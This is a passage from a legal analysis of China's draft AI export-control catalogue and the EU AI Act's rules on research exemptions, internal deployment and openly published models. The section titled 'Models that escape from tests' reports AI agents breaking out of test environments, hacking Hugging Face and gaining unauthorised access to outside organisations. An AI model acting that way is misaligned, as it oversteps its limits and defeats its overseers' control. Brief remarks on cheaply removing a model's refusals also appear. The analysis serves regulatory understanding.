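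The ministry describes automatic licensing with the phrase 即报即出, roughly "report it and it can go". It has not published the procedure, so it is unclear what a developer would have to submit or how long approval would take. Chinese trade law has traditionally used automatic licences to monitor trade in certain goods, and officials had to grant one to anyone who applied properly. If the final catalogue follows that practice, a developer would still have to apply, but officials could not refuse a proper application on the grounds that the model was dangerous.

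Officials would still have some room to stop a release. The ministry promises only that these exports will "basically" proceed on notice, and China Daily's *Draft revision aims to better streamline tech exports* (2026) refers to automatic licensing for "eligible" exports, which implies that some are ineligible. Liu Hongmei, a lawyer who took part in the ministries' consultations, explained to 玉渊谭天 that a model in a banned category could not be licensed at all. The ministries also plan to adjust the catalogue as technology develops, so they could move a kind of model from the restricted list to the banned one.

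The favourable treatment applies to open-sourcing, which the ministries have not defined for weights. Weights released under a permissive licence should qualify, but those licensed only for research are more doubtful, because many people would not call them open source. The exclusion covers techniques that researchers have already published, but the ministry's list of exports eligible for automatic licensing does not include a first academic paper. A scientist who wants to describe a restricted technique for the first time might therefore seem to need an ordinary export licence, which would be odd, since the policy aims to protect scientific exchange.

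### The registration duty

Until the revised catalogue takes effect, anyone exporting a listed technology must first register on the commerce ministry's online system. The announcement lists three situations: transferring ownership abroad, licensing technology in China for use abroad, and a change that puts the technology's owner or controller in foreign hands. The ministry can add others by notice. The requirement also covers exports that had begun but were not complete on 16 October.

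The list does not explicitly include publishing weights. However, a developer that publishes weights normally attaches a licence that lets people anywhere use them, which makes it a licence for use abroad. The registration form fits public downloads poorly because it has fields for the recipient, destination country and expected price, whereas a public download has no single recipient or destination and usually no price.

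The registrations by DeepSeek and MiniMax suggest that the duty covers publication. According to 玉渊谭天, both companies then completed open-source releases and licensing abroad. The report doesn't separate the two activities, so the companies might have registered only because of the foreign licences. It is also a commentary, with no authority over what the duty means. Still, since two leading competitors have registered, a laboratory about to publish a model above the thresholds would be unwise not to.

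Registration is less restrictive than licensing because the announcement sets no waiting period and lists no grounds for refusing a registration. The stated purposes are to learn what companies want to export and to guard against potential risks. But registration still gives officials enough notice of a release to stop it informally.

### Does keeping technology at home make it safer?

The official reasons include safety. Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026) reports that the ministry is concerned about losing control of technologies and about their improper spread. In its answers, the ministry also mentions non-state groups that might use AI to attack infrastructure. Others emphasise competition. In *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), trade professor Cui Fan told Global Times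 that updating the catalogue helps stop others from "cherry-picking" advanced Chinese technology. Alfredo Montufar-Helu of the consultancy Ankura told Reuters that the approach reflects a preference for keeping research and intellectual property in China while selling access abroad.

The draft would require developers to contact the government before an irreversible release, which is good timing for safety and which none of the service rules requires. Its compute threshold, which the Interim Measures lack, also focuses attention on the largest models.

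The registration form covers the parties, the destination, the technology, its use and its price, but the announcement does not require safety test results. An official could therefore have a complete file on a model without knowing whether it can help someone make a pathogen. According to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026), the draft would ban the export of techniques for genetically modifying pathogens and enhancing their traits. The AI entries that the ministry and the press have described include cyberattack tools but not models that could teach those pathogen techniques.

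The draft also treats private deals more strictly than open releases, which is the wrong way round for preventing misuse. A company needs an ordinary licence to install a restricted model for one foreign hospital, even though it knows the hospital and can include conditions in the contract. It would get an automatic licence if it released the same model openly to everyone in the world. Even vulnerability-finding technology, which the draft restricts because of its dangers, would apparently qualify for automatic licensing if its developer open-sourced it. The approach makes sense as industrial policy, since open models win foreign users for Chinese technology and a private deal may give an advantage to one competitor.

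玉渊谭天 defends the lenient treatment of open source on safety grounds. Training a top model takes tens of thousands of chips, but testing one takes far fewer, so open weights allow researchers and governments around the world to look for dangers and build safety tools. That is a good reason to publish most models, but a weaker one for a model with a serious danger that testers discover only a month after release. If testing takes as few chips as 玉渊谭天 says, the ministries could reasonably ask for it before granting the licence.

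The draft would improve safety somewhat, mainly by giving the government notice and a chance to intervene. It protects people abroad more than people in China, because a developer that managed to keep its downloads within the country would export nothing. The benefit would depend largely on whether the commerce ministry passes what it learns to people who can judge a model's capabilities.

### The three test cases under the draft

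Suppose again that all three developers are in mainland China, that meeting one test is enough, and that none of them trained on core or important data. Each model was trained with more than 10^26 operations, so each would be restricted technology. If a model had to meet all three tests, its status would also depend on its parameters and ranking.

Under the draft, the institute needs an export licence before it puts the weights online. The draft contains no general exemption for universities or research, and the institute's lack of revenue is irrelevant. Officials could also decide that the model's research-only terms mean it is not open source and so does not qualify for automatic licensing. Until the revision takes effect, the institute should probably register, since those terms let researchers abroad use the model.

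The company release is easier to classify because its permissive licence makes it open source on almost any definition. The firm would apply for an automatic export licence and could expect to get it. For now it should register, as DeepSeek and MiniMax did. Start-ups that later build services on the published weights have no export obligations for those weights, wherever they are based.

The internal model is outside the rules as long as it stays in China, however capable it is. If the firm copied it to a data centre in Singapore for its own engineers there, that would be an export even though no customer is involved, and it might qualify for automatic licensing if the firm owns the servers. A foreign takeover of the firm would also require registration under the temporary rules, even if the weights never moved.

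## The EU AI Act's exemptions for research

The EU AI Act, published in July 2024, has separate rules for AI models and AI systems. A system is a model combined with other components, such as a chat window or tools for running code. Providers of general-purpose models must document them and publish a summary of their training data. If a model may pose systemic risk, its provider must also evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. The duties for systems depend mainly on how they are used. The Act bans a few uses, such as social scoring, and sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" ones, such as hiring and medical devices.

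Under the Act, a provider's duties for an AI system start when it places the system on the market or puts it into service, which includes supplying it for the provider's own use in the Union. For general-purpose models, the Act refers only to placing on the market. The EU exemptions depend partly on why someone built a model and what they use it for, whereas the exclusion in China's Interim Measures depends on whether an organisation serves the public.

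### Where the exemptions are

Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development on a system or model before its provider places it on the market or puts it into service. Companies, as well as universities, can rely on this exemption, even for a product they plan to sell. It does not cover "testing in real world conditions", and other EU law, such as data protection law, still applies.

The exemption in Article 2(6) can continue after a system is first used. It covers AI systems and models, along with their output, "specifically developed and put into service" solely for scientific research and development. *Challenges in applying the EU AI act research exemptions* (Meszaros, Huys and Ioannidis, 2026) gives the example of a university that builds a system to analyse cancer images and uses it only for laboratory research. A system that a hospital's research unit develops and then uses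 in routine patient care is not exempt.

| Provision | What it exempts | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Article 2(6) | Systems and models for scientific research, including when in use | Research must be the sole purpose |
| Article 2(8) | Research, testing and development on any system or model | Ends at market placement or first use, and excludes real-world testing |
| Article 3(63) | Models used for research, development or prototyping, which fall outside the definition of a general-purpose model | Ends at market placement |
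| Recital 25 | Explains Articles 2(6) and 2(8) | Other systems used in research stay under the Act |
| Recital 109 | People who develop or use general-purpose models for scientific research | Not binding by itself |

Recital 109 of the EU AI Act would exempt anyone who develops *or* uses a general-purpose model for scientific research, whereas Article 2(6) requires a scientific purpose for both development and use. Recitals are introductory paragraphs that help courts interpret a law but cannot override its articles. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, a memorandum from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, notes the conflict and gives priority to the article.

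Articles 2(6) and 2(8) refer to "AI models" without qualification, so the more natural reading is that they cover general-purpose models. Wernick and Meding (2025), in *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices*, doubt this because general-purpose models have exemptions of their own.

### Is Article 2(8) redundant?

The legal scholar Michèle Finck argues in *In Search of the Lost Research Exemption* (2025) that Article 2(8) seems redundant. If the Act's duties begin only when a provider places something on the market or puts it into service, there is nothing to exempt before then. Pistillo similarly reads Article 2(8) as confirming the Act's scope rather than creating an exception to it.

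For general-purpose models, though, some duties apply before release. According to LexisNexis' *EU AI Act* (2025), a Commission question-and-answer paper accepts that providers must document training and testing, reduce sources of systemic risk, and notify the regulator if they expect a model to exceed the compute threshold. The EU's code of practice for these models also calls for signatories to assess risks throughout a model's life, including before release. Read literally, Article 2(8) would remove these duties before release, when they are most useful.

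The Act's duties on model providers can be compatible with the exemption in Article 2(8) if the duties cover the whole development of any model the provider eventually releases, and the exemption protects projects that never lead to a release. However, a developer may not know during training whether it will release the model. If it thinks it might, it has good reason to keep records and assess risks from the start.

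The sentence about real-world testing can make the Act apply before a product exists. The Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. A provider testing a high-risk system this way must either have a testing plan or join a regulatory sandbox, a testing programme that an authority supervises.

The Act does not define the phrase "real-world conditions" itself. Meszaros and colleagues imagine a diagnostic system in a hospital room that sends conversations back to a laboratory, where developers check its predictions. This may count as real-world testing because the developers are trying the system for its intended purpose, even though no doctor sees the results. Checking only the microphone or the data connection probably would not count. Developers could also split a diagnostic platform into three systems, submit one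 for an approved trial and keep the other two formally in the laboratory while feeding them the trial's data.

### Models that escape from tests

In summer 2026, an OpenAI agent broke out of its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Citing Euronews, Constantin (2026) reports in *AI must remain under human direction* that the Commission is investigating both developers. The Commission's AI Office, which has had the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August, judged the documents the developers had volunteered insufficient and sent formal requests for information.

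Lawyers quoted in the coverage argue that the Act does not cover testing because of its research exemption. In *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, Soares (2026) also reports that legal experts question how far the EU's powers extend when models move from controlled tests into real systems.

The real-world testing clause fits an accidental escape badly, even though the models reached real computers, because the definition describes a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose. The Commission has a better argument if the developer later releases the same model, since the duty to manage systemic risk then extends back to its development. That argument is weakest if the model is never released. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) quotes OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident, which found that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest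 confirmed role.

The requests do not settle whether the Act covers unreleased models. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said they cover topics including security, outside evaluation and monitoring of how models are used. The AI Office can ask about all of these for models that the companies already sell in Europe. It will have to take a position on unreleased models only if it tries to penalise a company for what one of them did.

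### What "sole purpose" requires

Article 2(6) exempts an AI system if research was the only purpose for both developing it and putting it into service. A system developed for research and then used for something else is not exempt. Meszaros and colleagues find the reverse case unclear. If a team starts building a tool to detect melanoma in patients but then decides to finish it purely for research, on a literal reading the tool may not qualify because of the team's original plan, even if nobody ever uses it on a patient.

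A university that buys a company's lung-cancer system and uses it only in experiments cannot claim the AI Act's research exemption, because the company did not develop the system solely for research. Under Recital 25, such systems remain subject to the Act even when people use them for research.

Mixed funding alone should not rule out the exemption, because the article refers to the system's purpose and not to who paid for it. Meszaros and colleagues treat an organisation's public or private status as only an indication. The GDPR, the EU's data-protection regulation, describes scientific research broadly enough to include privately funded work, though that description is not binding when interpreting the AI Act. A company's research unit could therefore qualify in principle.

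The exemptions are harder to apply when universities have industry partners. Public funders sometimes require universities to work with companies or to pass results to industry. Research can still be the sole purpose if the partner only contributes money or data, but if the contract gives the partner the right to put the system in its products, the university would struggle to show that research was the only purpose from the start. Bizzaro and Napolitano (2025), in *Balancing Innovation and Regulation*, criticise the exemptions for relying on a division between commercial and non-commercial research that no longer matches how laboratories work.

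The research exemption does not cover later commercial use, but the Act leaves open whether such use also removes the exemption for earlier work. Bizzaro and Napolitano ask whether someone would then have to check a trained model back to its origin, which they consider practically impossible. Penalising a laboratory for research that was lawful at the time would be unfair, but a provider that eventually sells a general-purpose model has to document how it trained the model, and it may be unable to reconstruct records it never kept.

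What a general-purpose model can do differs from why someone built it. An institute might train a language model that can write code, translate and give medical advice, but use it only to study how such models learn. The Act defines a system's intended purpose by the provider's own instructions, promotional materials and technical documentation, so a research label has some value as evidence. The label would count for much less if the institute had promised a model for local businesses in its funding application.

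It is also unclear how the exemption applies when a researcher puts a general-purpose model inside a system built for one experiment. Article 2(6) covers "AI systems or AI models", and Pistillo suggests that the "or" might let the system qualify even if the model does not. The model's provider would then keep its duties, but the researcher would have none for the experimental system.

### Publishing research for others to use

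Researchers often publish code and weights with their papers, and major machine-learning conferences encourage this. Wernick and Meding argue that the exemptions do not protect this practice enough. Article 2(6) refers to putting a system or model into service but not to placing it on the market, so it is better suited to an institute that uses its own model, or gives it directly to a research collaborator, than to one that uploads the model to a public site. If the upload counts as placing the model on the market, the Article 2(8) exemption ends at that point.

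Meszaros and colleagues read Article 2(6) more generously, as exempting systems placed on the market solely for research. The article's wording supports this reading less directly, though the rule would be sensible. Even on their reading, a licence that permits any use makes it hard to claim that research is the model's sole purpose. A research-only licence helps, but the developer cannot make users comply with it.

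Wernick and Meding consider three objections to their view. The first is that EU law protects the freedom of science as a fundamental right, so the Act's failure to mention publication should not count against researchers. They reply that the legislature dealt with that freedom by writing specific exemptions, which do not cover everything researchers do. The second is that academic publication is not a commercial activity. They think this reads the term too narrowly. The third is that the Act is product-safety law and research is not a product. They reply that the Act also protects fundamental rights. Their second reply matters most for universities, because if publication is not a commercial activity, it does not count as placing something on the market and needs no exemption.

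Wernick and Meding advise researchers to publish models without the surrounding system, and to state that the model is only for scientific research and not for high-risk uses. They say the licence should limit access to research, and people who download the model should accept that any other use changes its purpose and may make them responsible under the Act. This advice works best for specialised models in high-risk fields, where the duties apply to the system. Wernick and Meding accept that it fits general-purpose models poorly, since duties apply to those models themselves, and that a disclaimer does not excuse obvious dangers.

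They would prefer the EU to amend the Act or issue an official interpretation confirming researchers' freedom to publish. Publications could carry a label such as "pre-compliant", with safeguards to stop companies from using this route to avoid their duties. The case for such a change is strong for a doctoral student's image classifier, because fines for breaching the high-risk rules can reach €15 million. It is weaker for the largest general-purpose models, because a freedom to publish that ignored size and capability would equally protect a model that outsiders could adapt for cyberattacks.

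### Four routes to internal use

The Act does not expressly mention internal deployment, unlike California's law, which requires large developers to manage risks from it. Pistillo finds four ways the Act might still cover a system that a developer uses only in-house.

| Route | How it could cover internal use | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Putting a system into service, Article 2(1)(a) | A developer supplies a system to its own staff in the EU | What counts as use "in the Union" is unclear |
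| Placing a system on the market, Article 2(1)(a) | Use in the developer's own business counts as commercial activity | This stretches the ordinary meaning and nearly merges the two triggers |
| Deploying a system in the EU, Article 2(1)(b) | The developer or its staff use the system there | It makes the firm a deployer, with fewer duties than a provider |
| Using a system's output in the EU, Article 2(1)(c) | Staff abroad run the system and send results to colleagues in Europe | Outsiders could rarely trace the results |

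The first route is the strongest because the Act's definition of "putting into service" expressly includes a provider's own use. But the Act may impose few duties even when it applies. An internal coding agent is not usually a high-risk system, while a system that ranks employees for promotion could be. The rules most relevant to a powerful internal model are those for general-purpose models, which apply only if the model is placed on the market.

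To close this gap, Pistillo relies on Recital 97, under which a model should count as placed on the market when its provider integrates it into the provider's own system and puts that system into service. Developers usually combine a model with an interface, tools and permissions, and the result is a system. The model inside an internal coding agent would therefore fall under the Act's rules for general-purpose models. Pistillo adds that otherwise the Act would oddly cover internal systems built on weaker, specialised models but not those built on the most capable ones.

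The reasoning is coherent but contestable, because it relies on Recital 97 to treat internal use as market placement, although the articles define market placement as supply on the Union market. If Recital 109 cannot widen the exemption in Article 2(6), as Pistillo argues, then Recital 97 arguably cannot widen the definition of market placement either. The best answer is that Recital 97 only clarifies a vague phrase, which EU courts allow recitals to do.

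Under Recital 97, the model duties should also not apply if a provider uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. A tool that summarises meetings would fall within this exclusion. A model that writes most of the code for a company's public chatbot might not, though the company could argue that the model is useful but not essential.

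The recital's next sentence provides that general-purpose models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties, which supports covering the largest models. But the recital then repeats that the definition excludes models used solely for research, development and prototyping before market placement. A developer could argue that its internal model falls outside the definition and so cannot be a general-purpose model with systemic risk.

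In *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野*, a commentary on the Commission's requests, 张颖 (2026) argues that the AI Act's definitions leave a structural gap. A provider is someone who places a model on the market, and the definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research before that point. Together, these definitions suggest that the duties depend on a release. 张颖 thinks legislators had finished, static models in mind.

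The Commission's 2025 guidelines offer some support for covering internal use, since they list a model used for internal processes as an example of market placement. Read with Recital 97, the example most likely refers only to internal processes that are essential to a product or service or that affect people's rights. Even Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025), its summary of the memorandum, accepts that the question remains open.

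### Scientific and product-oriented research

If the Act does cover internal use, a developer may argue that its model is exempt under Article 2(6) because staff use it for research. Whether that argument holds depends largely on the kind of research. Recital 25 treats product-oriented research separately and exempts it only until the resulting system or model is placed on the market or put into service.

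The exemptions apply differently to a model that researchers are studying and a model they are using as a tool. Suppose a company uses model A to design and train model B. Article 2(8) can exempt the work on B, which is still in development, but not A, which the company has already put to use. A can be exempt only under Article 2(6), which requires the company to have developed and used it only for scientific research.

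The Act defines neither scientific nor product-oriented research, so Pistillo turns to REACH, the EU's 2006 regulation on chemicals. REACH defines scientific research as experiments, analysis or research carried out under controlled conditions, using less than one tonne of a substance a year. Product-oriented research is work to develop products or to develop a substance further, such as scaling up production in a pilot plant. Pistillo draws two tests from these definitions, one based on the scale of the work and the other on its purpose.

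Applied to AI, the tests would probably exempt small models that researchers train to deceive or misbehave in order to study that behaviour. They would also exempt models built for interpretability research, which tries to work out how a model computes its answers. OpenAI, for example, trained models similar to the now outdated GPT-2 with most of their weights forced to zero, which made their calculations easier to follow. Training methods that fix weaknesses in a company's current models, or make its chips work more efficiently, would count as product-oriented.

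Pistillo acknowledges problems with both the size test and the purpose test. The Large Hadron Collider is huge and clearly scientific, so size alone cannot separate science from product development. Purpose is hard to judge because a general discovery about how models learn may become the basis of next year's product. The GDPR includes technological development in its description of scientific research and sets no limit on scale.

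The one-tonne limit also transfers badly to AI. With chemicals, a larger quantity usually means more people could come into contact with the substance. But a single copy of a model's weights can do a great deal of work, and the computation used to train it does not show how many people it could affect. "Controlled conditions" is a more useful idea. The European Chemicals Agency takes this to mean having procedures to limit people's exposure to a substance and the risks from it. A comparable test for an AI laboratory would cover whether the model can reach the internet, who can use it and whether staff can stop it. However, Article 2(6) does not require these precautions, so a court might decline to add them.

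It is also hard to say when the Article 2(8) exemption stops applying, because staff can gradually move from testing a model to relying on it. GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before its public release, and a company could call all of such a period testing.

### Guidance and amendments in 2026

The EU amended the Act in 2026. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the Council's final approval in June. The amendments postponed the main high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028, according to William Fry's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*. The delay gave researchers working on high-risk systems more time, but the amendments did not settle what the exemptions mean, and lawyers were still arguing in the autumn about how they apply to unreleased models.

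EOC's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, which reproduces a Commission text, records researchers' requests for clearer guidance on Articles 2(6) and 2(8), especially for pre-clinical research and product development. The Commission does not appear to have published such guidance by early December 2026. Guidance written mainly for medical research might not answer the hardest questions about general-purpose models.

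The AI Office is at least following the use of AI to automate AI research. It presented a review of the subject to the Act's Advisory Forum in November, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

### The institute release and the internal model

Articles 2(8) and 3(63) exempt the institute's work while it trains its model, as long as it does not test a system in real-world conditions. If it then shares the weights only with a few named research partners, it has a good argument for exemption under Article 2(6), because everyone involved develops or uses the model for science.

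Publishing the weights for anyone to download is riskier. The research-only licence, the institute's lack of revenue and Recital 109 all support the claim that the purpose is scientific. But Article 2(6) doesn't mention market placement, and if a court borrows the laboratory-scale test from REACH, a training run of 2×10^26 operations is far too large to meet it. The institute should not assume that the exemption will protect it after publication. Its better defence may be that a free academic release is not a commercial activity.

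Whether the Act covers the internal model depends first on where the model and its output are used. If the firm's staff use the model only in California and nobody uses its output in the EU, the Act probably does not apply. But if engineers in Dublin use it in a coding agent to help build the firm's next commercial model, the firm has put a system into service in the Union. Calling the work research would not be enough to qualify for the exemption in Article 2(6), because the engineers are developing a product.

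The firm's duties for the model itself depend on Recital 97. The model's training compute is thirty times the level at which the Act presumes systemic risk, and the firm may need the model to build what it sells, so it is reasonable to argue that the Act covers the model. The firm can reply that it has never supplied the model to anyone on the Union market. If the firm moved the model to a sealed laboratory and used it only for interpretability research, it would still have trouble claiming the research exemption in Article 2(6), because it trained the model for its business.

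## The EU AI Act and models published for download

If the research exemptions do not protect a published model, its developer's duties depend on whether publishing the weights counts as placing the model on the market. Under the Act's definitions it usually does, even when anyone can download the weights for free. The main doubt concerns publishers that are not businesses.

### From upload to market placement

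Under Article 3(3), a provider is a person, company, public authority or other body that develops a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name. A university can therefore be a provider. Articles 3(9) and 3(10) define placing on the market with the usual test of EU product law. A provider meets it by making the model available in the Union for the first time, which means supplying it "in the course of a commercial activity", whether paid or free.

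Recital 97 lists direct download among the ways to place a model on the market, along with software libraries, APIs and physical copies. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add the first upload to a public catalogue, hub or repository. If a developer uploads its model to a third-party site such as Hugging Face, the developer, not the site, is the provider.

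Uploading a model therefore counts as supplying it, whether or not it is free, and the first upload that people in the EU can use counts as first making it available. The only remaining condition is that the supply must be part of a commercial activity. Neither Recital 97 nor the Commission's list removes this condition, since both describe ways of supplying a model rather than reasons for supplying it. For the general meaning of market placement, the Commission refers to its Blue Guide, a 2022 handbook on EU product rules.

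### When a free release is commercial

The Blue Guide describes commercial activity as supplying goods in a business-related context, which non-profit organisations can also do. Authorities decide case by case, considering how regularly the organisation supplies products, the product's characteristics and the supplier's intentions. Occasional supplies by charities and hobbyists normally fall outside the rules.

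A company that gives away weights can rarely use this as a defence. It may have business reasons for the release, such as recruiting engineers, winning customers for its other products or undercutting a competitor. The structure of the Act also supports covering free releases. Article 53(2) relieves providers of free and open-source models of some duties, but only if they do not make money from the model. If giving a model away were never commercial, these developers would not be providers and would need no relief.

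That argument shows that some free releases are commercial, but it doesn't show that a university's releases are. A single release that lets other researchers check a published result looks like an occasional supply. It is harder to call a release non-commercial when the institute behind it publishes a new model every few months, competes with commercial models or has an industrial sponsor with rights to the results.

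Wernick and Meding think that treating academic publication as non-commercial is too narrow, but a footnote in the guidelines gives universities some support. The Commission raised its size threshold for general-purpose models after finding that several of its smaller reference models came from "non-commercial actors", such as academic groups and research non-profits, which had trained them only for research. It considered these models unrepresentative of what the Act should cover. But it did not exempt the groups themselves. The models used fewer than 10^23 operations, at most one two-thousandth of the figure for the institute release.

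The Cyber Resilience Act, another EU law adopted in 2024, is clearer about what counts as commercial activity. Its recitals treat supplying free and open-source software as non-commercial if the maker does not monetise it. They treat development by non-profits the same way if all earnings after costs go to non-profit aims. The AI Act has no equivalent passage on commercial activity. A court could apply the same approach to the AI Act, or it could conclude that the legislature knew how to write such a rule and chose not to. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding answer.

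### Which models are general-purpose

A model's range of abilities is hard to measure, so the guidelines give an indicative test. A model is probably general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video.

The Commission chose this figure as typical of a model with about a billion parameters and a large amount of training data. By the usual formula, training an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × 8×10^9 × 1.5×10^13 = 7.2×10^23 operations, about seven times the threshold. Models of that size can run on a good laptop, so the test covers many models far from the frontier.

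The test has exceptions. A model trained with 10^24 operations is not general-purpose if it can only transcribe speech, while a smaller model is general-purpose if it is unusually versatile. The European Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, but they do not bind developers or courts.

### What open publication removes

Article 53(1) requires the provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to firms that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the model's training data. A provider outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. Publishing the model under a free and open-source licence removes some of these duties.

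| Duty | Ordinary model | Free and open-source model | Model with systemic risk, under any licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information for downstream firms | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| EU representative, for foreign providers | Yes | No | Yes |
| Notification to the Commission | No | No | Yes |
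| Evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports and security | No | No | Yes |

The reasoning behind the exemption is that a start-up downloading the model already gets much of what the provider would otherwise have to send it. To qualify, the provider must publish the weights along with information on the model's architecture and use, including its inputs and outputs, its capabilities and limitations, and the technical means needed to build it into a system.

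The copyright policy and the summary are still required because weights show little about the training data. The policy must cover how the developer identifies and respects copyright owners' opt-outs from text and data mining. These duties are substantial for a small laboratory that collected its data from the web.

### Conditions on the licence

A free and open-source licence must let anyone access, use, modify and redistribute the model. The publisher may require users to credit the publisher or to share modified versions on similar terms. It may also verify users' identities for security, provided it does not discriminate unfairly, for example by country of origin.

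The European Commission lists restrictions that disqualify a licence:

- limits to research or non-commercial use
- bans on redistribution
- a requirement for a further licence once a product has more than a certain number of users
- a separate commercial licence for particular uses.

Specific safety terms are acceptable if they are proportionate and objective and restrict uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. A ban on using the model to design weapons should be acceptable, but a ban on all commercial use is not, even if the developer imposes it out of caution.

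The provider also must not monetise the model. Monetisation includes charging businesses while letting academics use the model for free, and selling support that the model needs to work. It also includes collecting users' personal data in exchange for access, unless the provider needs the data only for security and gains nothing commercially. Hosting the model only on the provider's own site counts if visitors have to pay or see paid advertisements. But a company can sell optional support, extensions or a premium version, as long as the open model remains free and usable without them.

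### The cost of a research-only licence

A model released under a research-only licence therefore does not qualify for the open-source exemption. Suppose two universities each publish a model trained with 5×10^24 operations, and both count as providers. The university that uses a permissive licence needs only a copyright policy and a training-data summary. The university that restricts its model to research must also prepare the documentation and the information for downstream firms, although fewer firms may lawfully use its model. If that university is in Canada, it also needs a representative in the EU.

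The research label can still help at an earlier stage, as evidence that the release is not commercial and as support for a claim to the scientific-research exemption in Article 2(6). If either argument succeeds, the university has no duties as a provider, but if both fail, it has more duties than it would under a permissive licence. A community guide for developers, *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* (2025), refers to full or partial exemptions for models developed for research or released under a free and open-source licence. A developer that relies on a research-only licence for these exemptions could qualify for neither.

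A university that restricts its model to researchers as a precaution faces more paperwork than one that lets anyone use its model for any purpose, which is a poor incentive for safety. The Commission's reading follows closely from the Act, which grants the exemption only if users may freely use the model, so changing this result would probably require an amendment.

### Why systemic risk removes the exemption

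The Act presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations. The Commission can also designate a model below this threshold if it has equivalent capabilities or impact. In either case the provider loses the open-source exemption and must meet the heavier duties in Article 55.

The exemption is based on transparency about how a model works, which does not show whether the model can help someone attack a power grid. According to Recital 112, early notice is especially important for models that a developer plans to release as open source, because compliance measures may be harder to carry out after release.

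A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. Developers reserve computing power for large training runs well in advance, so the guidelines call for an estimate before the main run starts. If that estimate is above 10^25, the two-week period starts when the estimate is made. For the institute's 58-day run, the notice would reach the Commission at least six weeks before training finished.

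The notice contains the compute estimate to two significant figures, such as 2.3×10^25, and an explanation of how the provider calculated it. Like China's export registration form, it does not include safety test results. The provider does not need permission to continue training or to publish, but the European Commission learns from the notice which developers to watch. The Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that the duty to notify covers open-source models.

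A provider can argue that its model, as an exception, poses no systemic risk. The provider must show this, for example with actual or forecast benchmark results, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. The Commission compares the model with the most advanced ones at that time, so the argument should become easier to make for models slightly above the threshold as the most advanced models improve. But the Commission will not accept safeguards as a reason, since they reduce a model's risks without changing its capabilities.

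### Continuing duties for a model that cannot be recalled

The duties to assess and reduce systemic risk last for the model's whole life, which the Commission counts from the start of the main training run. A developer releasing open weights has to do most of the useful work before the upload, but can still study misuse and issue warnings afterwards. Signatories to the EU's code of practice likewise protect a model's weights only until they publish or securely delete them.

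People who modify the model rarely take over these duties. Under the guidelines, a modifier becomes a new provider if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. One indication of such a change is that the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original model. For the company release, that threshold is 10^26 operations. If the original model has systemic risk and the modifier cannot find out or estimate its training compute, the threshold is a third of 10^25, or about 3.3×10^24 operations.

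Removing a model's refusals usually takes far less computation than that. Someone who republishes a model without its refusals could therefore change its risks greatly while staying well below the threshold. The Commission could argue that the threshold is only a guide and that the change in risk is what counts. Otherwise, responsibility stays with the original provider. The Commission justifies the threshold partly by saying that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how very large modifications will change a model's risks. This implies that the provider should foresee the effects of smaller ones, including fine-tuning that removes safeguards and takes little computation.

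### Open-source systems

Article 2(12) contains a separate, broader exemption for AI systems, but it does not cover general-purpose models. It exempts a system released under a free and open-source licence unless the provider places it on the market or puts it into service as a high-risk system, or the system falls under the Act's prohibitions or its transparency rules for chatbots and generated content. The exemption would normally cover an open-source program that sorts photographs, but not one for choosing job applicants.

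Under Recital 97, the rules for general-purpose models continue to apply when a model is part of a system. So a developer cannot use Article 2(12) to avoid those rules by building the model into an open-source chat program.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, extended the AI Act's prohibitions to systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban has applied since 2 December. It covers systems intended for this purpose, and systems that lack reasonable safeguards and foreseeably produce such material without significant technical modification.

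Users of open-source image generators can leave out a separate filter, so a provider that relies only on one may find it hard to show that its safeguards are adequate. If people get round the safeguards, the provider must take reasonable corrective measures, and a recital takes into account its release method, including open-source release. The ban refers to AI systems, so it is less certain whether it applies to someone who publishes only weights.

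### Publishers outside the Union

The Act applies to anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based. A Chinese or American laboratory that uploads weights for people in Europe to download is a provider if it acts commercially. It must appoint an EU representative before uploading them unless the open-source exemption applies. Models with systemic risk never qualify for that exemption.

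A laboratory may instead supply its model only outside the EU, to a firm that later builds it into a system for the European market. The European Commission then treats the model as placed on the EU market when the system arrives, and the laboratory is still the provider. The laboratory can avoid being the provider by clearly and unequivocally excluding distribution and use in the EU, including use in systems meant for the EU. The firm that brings the system to Europe then becomes the model's provider.

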